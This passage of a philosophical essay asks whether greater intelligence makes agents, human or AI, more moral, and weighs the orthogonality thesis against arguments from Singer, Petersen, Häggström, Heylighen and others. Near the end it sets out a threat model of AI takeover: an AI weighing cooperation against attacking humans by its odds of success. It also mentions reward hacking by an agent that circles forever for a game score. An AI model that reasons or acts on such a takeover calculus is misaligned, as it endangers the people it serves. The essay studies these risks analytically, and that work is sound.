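All the language models in these experiments learned from human writing, and their developers then trained them to be helpful. This shared training limits what comparisons between models can show, just as shared empathy and guilt limit what studies of human intelligence can show. If more capable models behave better, that may be because they make better use of what they learned about human norms. We could not infer from that result how the same capability would affect an agent that never learned from people.

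Training also differs between developers, and these differences can produce almost any relationship between capability and cooperation. Among the Claude models that Affonso tested, the cheaper ones cooperated about 40% of the time and the more capable ones about 70%. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Whether someone concluded that capability makes models more or less cooperative would depend on which of these groups they studied. Affonso attributes the differences to how each company trains its models, though he cannot identify which part of the training is responsible.

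Developers can change some of these constants, which researchers studying people cannot do. They can test a model before training it to be helpful, or give copies of one model different training, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Removing the influence of human text is much harder, because a language model gets most of its abilities from that text. The agents in the apple games never read any human text, but they could do little except play those games. None of these experiments includes a broadly intelligent agent with neither social motives nor training on human text.

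## Could intelligence produce moral motives by itself?

The argument from shared motives assumes that a mind's intelligence does not determine whether it has empathy, guilt and other social motives. Some philosophers and AI researchers disagree and think a mind that started out caring about nobody could come to care about others as it grew more intelligent. If they are right, it matters much less that the people in studies of intelligence and morality all had social motives already.

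People who think intelligence produces moral motives by itself are claiming that b in the equation for moral behaviour, the effect of intelligence in a mind without social motives, is positive. Some hold that reasoning uncovers moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them. Others hold that clever agents will see that kindness is in their interest, and still others that no mind can become very intelligent without acquiring sensible values.

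### The escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning widens moral concern. He starts with animals that evolved to help their relatives and return favours. Once such animals can talk, they have to defend their conduct to each other, and "it's good for me" persuades nobody else. A speaker needs reasons that the whole group could accept, which means treating his own interests as no more important than his neighbour's. People who reason like this then find it hard to justify limiting their concern to their own tribe, nation or species.

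Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who takes the first step doesn't choose where it ends. He illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who came across a theorem of Euclid's and thought it impossible. The proof relied on an earlier proof, and that one on another, and Hobbes followed them back until he had to accept the theorem.

Moral argument can change what people do. In a 2020 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Campus restaurant receipts later showed that, among larger purchases, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. A later study found a similar fall whether or not students had also watched film of factory farms, so the argument probably caused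 some of the change.

This result is consistent with David Hume's view of reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He accepted that reasoning can show people how to get what they want, and that it can remove a desire that rests on a mistake. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But Hume thought reasoning could not create a desire on its own. He held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

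On this view, the students ate less meat because they already disliked cruelty and the argument showed them that they were paying for it. Singer's escalator would also need a motive, such as sympathy or a wish to justify oneself to others, and the group-living animals he describes have both. Singer has since come to believe in objective moral truths that reason can discover, which would make the starting motives less important.

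Someone can reject Hume's view and still accept the orthogonality thesis. The forum post *General purpose intelligence* describes the thesis as related to Hume's view but narrower, because it concerns intelligence and final goals instead of reason and morality. Bostrom uses this difference in a passage quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*. He says the thesis could be true even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever else it takes to understand those facts.

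### Can a machine learn what to want?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Petersen (2016) tries to derive ethics from intelligence, using mostly premises Bostrom accepts. He begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal completely. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether clips still count if all the paper they could hold has been turned into clips. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal was.

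The idea that an agent could learn new final goals by reasoning faces a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason was already its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means adjusting beliefs and vague goals together until they fit. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

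Coherence must also hold over time. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she hires thugs to drag her there. Street says Hortense is at war with herself, and Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must treat its future selves as partners.

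Petersen then extends the argument to other people's goals. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so an artificial agent will find no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goals. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the agent and its designers either, because their intentions help determine what its goal is. A paperclip maker would see that its designers wanted clips people could use. If the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the agent would also see that her goals grew out of other people's. It would then look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

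The step backwards seems the weakest. A daughter can know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a dentist and still become a painter without being incoherent. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to a related view, that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His summary of the argument contains six claims. If they were independent and each 82% likely, there would be about a 30% chance that all six were true. He also concedes that the argument may not apply to an agent with a simple goal, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely specified clip.

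### How much has to be true?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) answers two philosophers who held that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and improve them. He lists three things that would have to be true for moral truth to make a superintelligence good: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (which he calls moral cognitivism), and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (a form of moral internalism). He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

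In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Dung, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

Even a moral superintelligence might not be safe for people. Häggström points out that the true morality might be to maximise pleasure, in which case a moral superintelligence should turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure. The philosopher Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, also doubts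 that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating "killer apes" like us to survive in our present form.

Like Dung, Häggström argues that an AI would judge any new goal by its current one. He describes an exceptional case in which an AI would still change its goal. A stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-making AI switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises it a mountain of 10¹⁷ clips if it does. The paperclip maker would agree for the sake of the clips. Häggström also admits that his argument is a little circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

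People sometimes seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, but Dung suggests that their real final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. He also suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans. If so, even proof that reasoning makes people more moral would not show that it does the same for AI.

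### What can philosophers learn from psychopaths?

Strong internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it. The standard counterexample is the amoralist, who can say correctly what is right and wrong but doesn't care. Psychopaths may be real cases. However, Dung explains that finding such a person would not refute internalism, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists can say that the psychopath uses the word "wrong" without fully meaning it, or only to report what other people call wrong.

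Internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments motivate whoever makes them, offers no reassurance about a superintelligence. If one said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalists would say that it had never made a sincere moral judgment. Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgments move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. If being normal includes having empathy and guilt, that view is quite close to the argument from shared motives.

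The philosopher Shaun Nichols used psychopaths as evidence against the idea that morality comes from reason. For a 2002 paper, he asked students about a psychopath who hurts and kills people for money, says he knows that hurting others is wrong, and doesn't care. Most students said the man really did understand that it was wrong. This suggests that people ordinarily think someone can understand morality without being moved by it. Nichols also argued that no defect in psychopaths' reasoning explains their abnormal moral judgment, so the fault probably lies in their emotions.

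Jeanette Kennett replied that psychopaths reason poorly about what to do. They neglect their own futures as well as other people's interests, which suggests that they don't take reasons seriously in general. She contrasted them with autistic people, many of whom find it hard to tell what others feel but are very conscientious, sometimes because they have worked out explicit rules for treating people fairly. She concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, and that empathy isn't essential.

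Critics answered that many autistic people have trouble mainly with cognitive empathy and are upset by suffering once they notice it. So these cases don't show morality arising in people who lack social motives. Even if Kennett is right about psychopaths, an artificial agent could, unlike them, pursue its own long-term goals with great care and still give no weight to anyone else's.

Studies of conduct are more useful than arguments over the word "judgment". If reasoning alone could make people good, intelligence should improve conduct even in those with hardly any empathy or guilt. If Hume is right, intelligence should mostly help them get what they already want. Several studies of callous offenders found that the more intelligent ones behaved worse, which somewhat favours Hume, but this evidence is fragile. A rationalist can also answer that even the most intelligent offenders had not reasoned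 far enough. No study of people could confirm or refute the claim that moral truth becomes clear only to minds far more intelligent than any human.

### Does kindness always pay?

A more modest hope is that a selfish but intelligent agent will be kind because kindness is useful to it. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead to benevolence, the last of which goes beyond self-interest.

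- An agent might help others because they will reward it for helping or punish it for doing harm.
- It might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind. Customers who can tell that a shopkeeper would be honest even in the dark will trust him with more of their business, so real honesty can be worth having.
- It might come to value people's welfare for its own sake.

They conclude that each route is either too weak or unlikely to work for a very intelligent AI unless its designers prepare for it. *Benevolence*, a wiki entry by JoshuaFox (2012), gives the reasons. Rewards, punishments and reputation matter only between agents of roughly equal power. An AI far more intelligent than humans would have little to gain from their help or trust and little to fear from their anger, which blocks the first two routes. The entry calls the last one a Kantian shift, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who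 described people coming to value goodness for itself. A powerful AI would be unlikely to make this shift because changing its goals would usually make it worse at achieving the ones it has.

The reasoning about rewards depends on power more than on intelligence. A very intelligent AI with no access to money, machinery or allies would still need human cooperation, and an AI surrounded by equally strong rivals might have to care what they thought of it. But those rivals would protect humans only if they cared how the AI treated humans.

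Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, agrees that engineers should deliberately build in benevolence, but he doubts parts of the argument. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to show how little the strong need to care about the weak, and Cannon responds by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. He also thinks that ruthlessly pursuing simple goals could be self-defeating, since nobody can win at chess or make money after destroying everything that makes chess or money possible. He notes that people and even existing programs have competing goals whose influence changes with context, and he questions whether an agent too inflexible to adjust its goals would count as superintelligent.

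The animal rights movement is an awkward example for Cannon because its members mostly feel for animals already, and they didn't join expecting animals to help them in return. His point about self-defeating goals is better, but it gives an AI a reason to protect only what its goal requires. An AI that wanted to win at chess would need an opponent, but not necessarily a human one.

Even if an AI doesn't care about people, people might be able to make cooperation more attractive to it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests building AI systems whose demands humans could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI gains from cooperating and from attacking successfully. Suppose an AI values cooperation at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It does better by cooperating if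 its chance of success is below 60%. If it has modest wants and values cooperation at 95, attacking is the better option only if that chance is above 95%. This could restrain an AI of moderate strength, but not one that was certain to win.

Human data provide a better test of this version than of the others. If intelligence made people kind whether or not they gained by it, more intelligent people should be more generous even to those who can't reward or punish them. If intelligence works through self-interest, they should cooperate more than others only when they will meet a partner again. The experiments fit the second prediction better. More intelligent players cooperated more in repeated games but less in an anonymous one-shot game, and they were not consistently more generous when the other player had no say. The Swedish men who gave to charity fit the first prediction better, though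 their giving may reflect sympathy or a wish for admiration. However, none of the people studied was powerful enough to do without other people.

### Do intelligence and values develop together?

Both of the previous replies treat intelligence and values as separate and ask whether one can change the other. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the systems theorist Heylighen argues that they were never separate. An agent that tried to examine every possible consequence before acting would never act. In chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns gives around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Animals cope because their values filter for what is relevant. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without analyzing its chemistry.

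Heylighen argues that language models solve the problem by learning human values along with human knowledge, since their training text contains both. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He says a model that designed a paperclip factory would never propose feeding people into it, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

Chess also shows a weakness in the argument. Chess programs now beat every human player, and they too examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. They filter positions by estimating which ones lead to a win, and that estimate involves no concern for anyone. An intelligent agent probably needs some way to tell what matters, but its goal could be to make paperclips. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness, so the filters that animals evolved are not especially moral either.

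Heylighen argues that the moral part of a language model's values comes from the people who wrote the text. This is a good reason to expect such models to behave better than Bostrom's sand-counting AI, but it gives little reason to think that intelligence made them good. Heylighen also says that the models' values are acquired preferences with no inner drive behind them, and that the models still need safeguards because some users will try to misuse them. The forum post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a similarly limited claim. It accepts that Hume's gap between facts and values is a strong argument about an agent's final goal, but considers it a weaker argument about how the agent pursues that goal.

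Dung discusses a more cautious version from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters for forming true beliefs may have a common basis, so that it would be hard to remove one ability without damaging the other. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Dung replies that an agent might notice what matters morally and still not care. He adds that programmers can train large networks to pursue almost any reward, including a video game score that an agent earns by going in circles forever. But he leaves open whether an agent could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward. If only some goals allow that kind of learning, intelligence would limit which goals an agent could have.

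If planning depends on having values, people who lose the ability to value things should plan badly even if they do well on intelligence tests. EVR, the accountant who could spend hours choosing a restaurant after his brain injury, is striking evidence for this prediction. But he struggled with choices of every kind, including those that affected only himself. To show that planning requires moral values in particular, researchers would need to find that callous people with a clear sense of their own interests also plan badly. The link between psychopathy and lower intelligence is too weak to suggest this.

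### Would selection favour intelligence itself?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a different link between intelligence and goals. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, but argues that such a goal probably wouldn't survive. As the agent's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what still counted as a paperclip. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have this extra work, and so would probably win over time.

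An older forum post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, similarly argues that an AI that wasted no effort on paperclips would displace AIs that did. It treats human morality as another product of selection that hides from people their underlying goal of propagating themselves.

One reader of the April essay objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds someone could design, and that nobody thinks all goals are equally likely to win a competition. Others noted that thinking uses resources, so simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat clever ones, much as ants thrive without being clever. Another doubted that new knowledge changes goals much, because physics students who learn quantum mechanics don't usually change their taste in art. Someone else replied that losing a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal.

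The author regards lock-in as the most serious difficulty. An AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because no rival would then be left to replace it. The author replies that even an unopposed AI would have to repair itself, manage its descendants and prepare for surprises, and that intelligence helps with all of these. That seems right, but an AI could do all this in order to make paperclips.

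Even if the author is right, humans would have little reason to feel safe. The argument predicts that agents will value intelligence, not people, and the author writes in the comments that the essay is not an argument that peaceful coexistence is likely.

The essay offers human history as weak evidence that intelligence can reshape goals. Evolution gave people urges to explore the next valley and impress their neighbours, and they went on to build rockets and particle colliders. If intelligence does reshape goals, more intelligent people should care more about knowledge and abstract questions. If it only helps people pursue fixed goals, they should want much the same things as everyone else but get more of them. Personality research fits the first prediction a little better, since intelligence is more clearly linked to openness to experience than to compassion. But curious people may score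 higher on tests because they have spent more time learning, so the correlation doesn't show that intelligence made them curious. Nearly everyone in these studies also started with some curiosity, which an artificial mind might lack.
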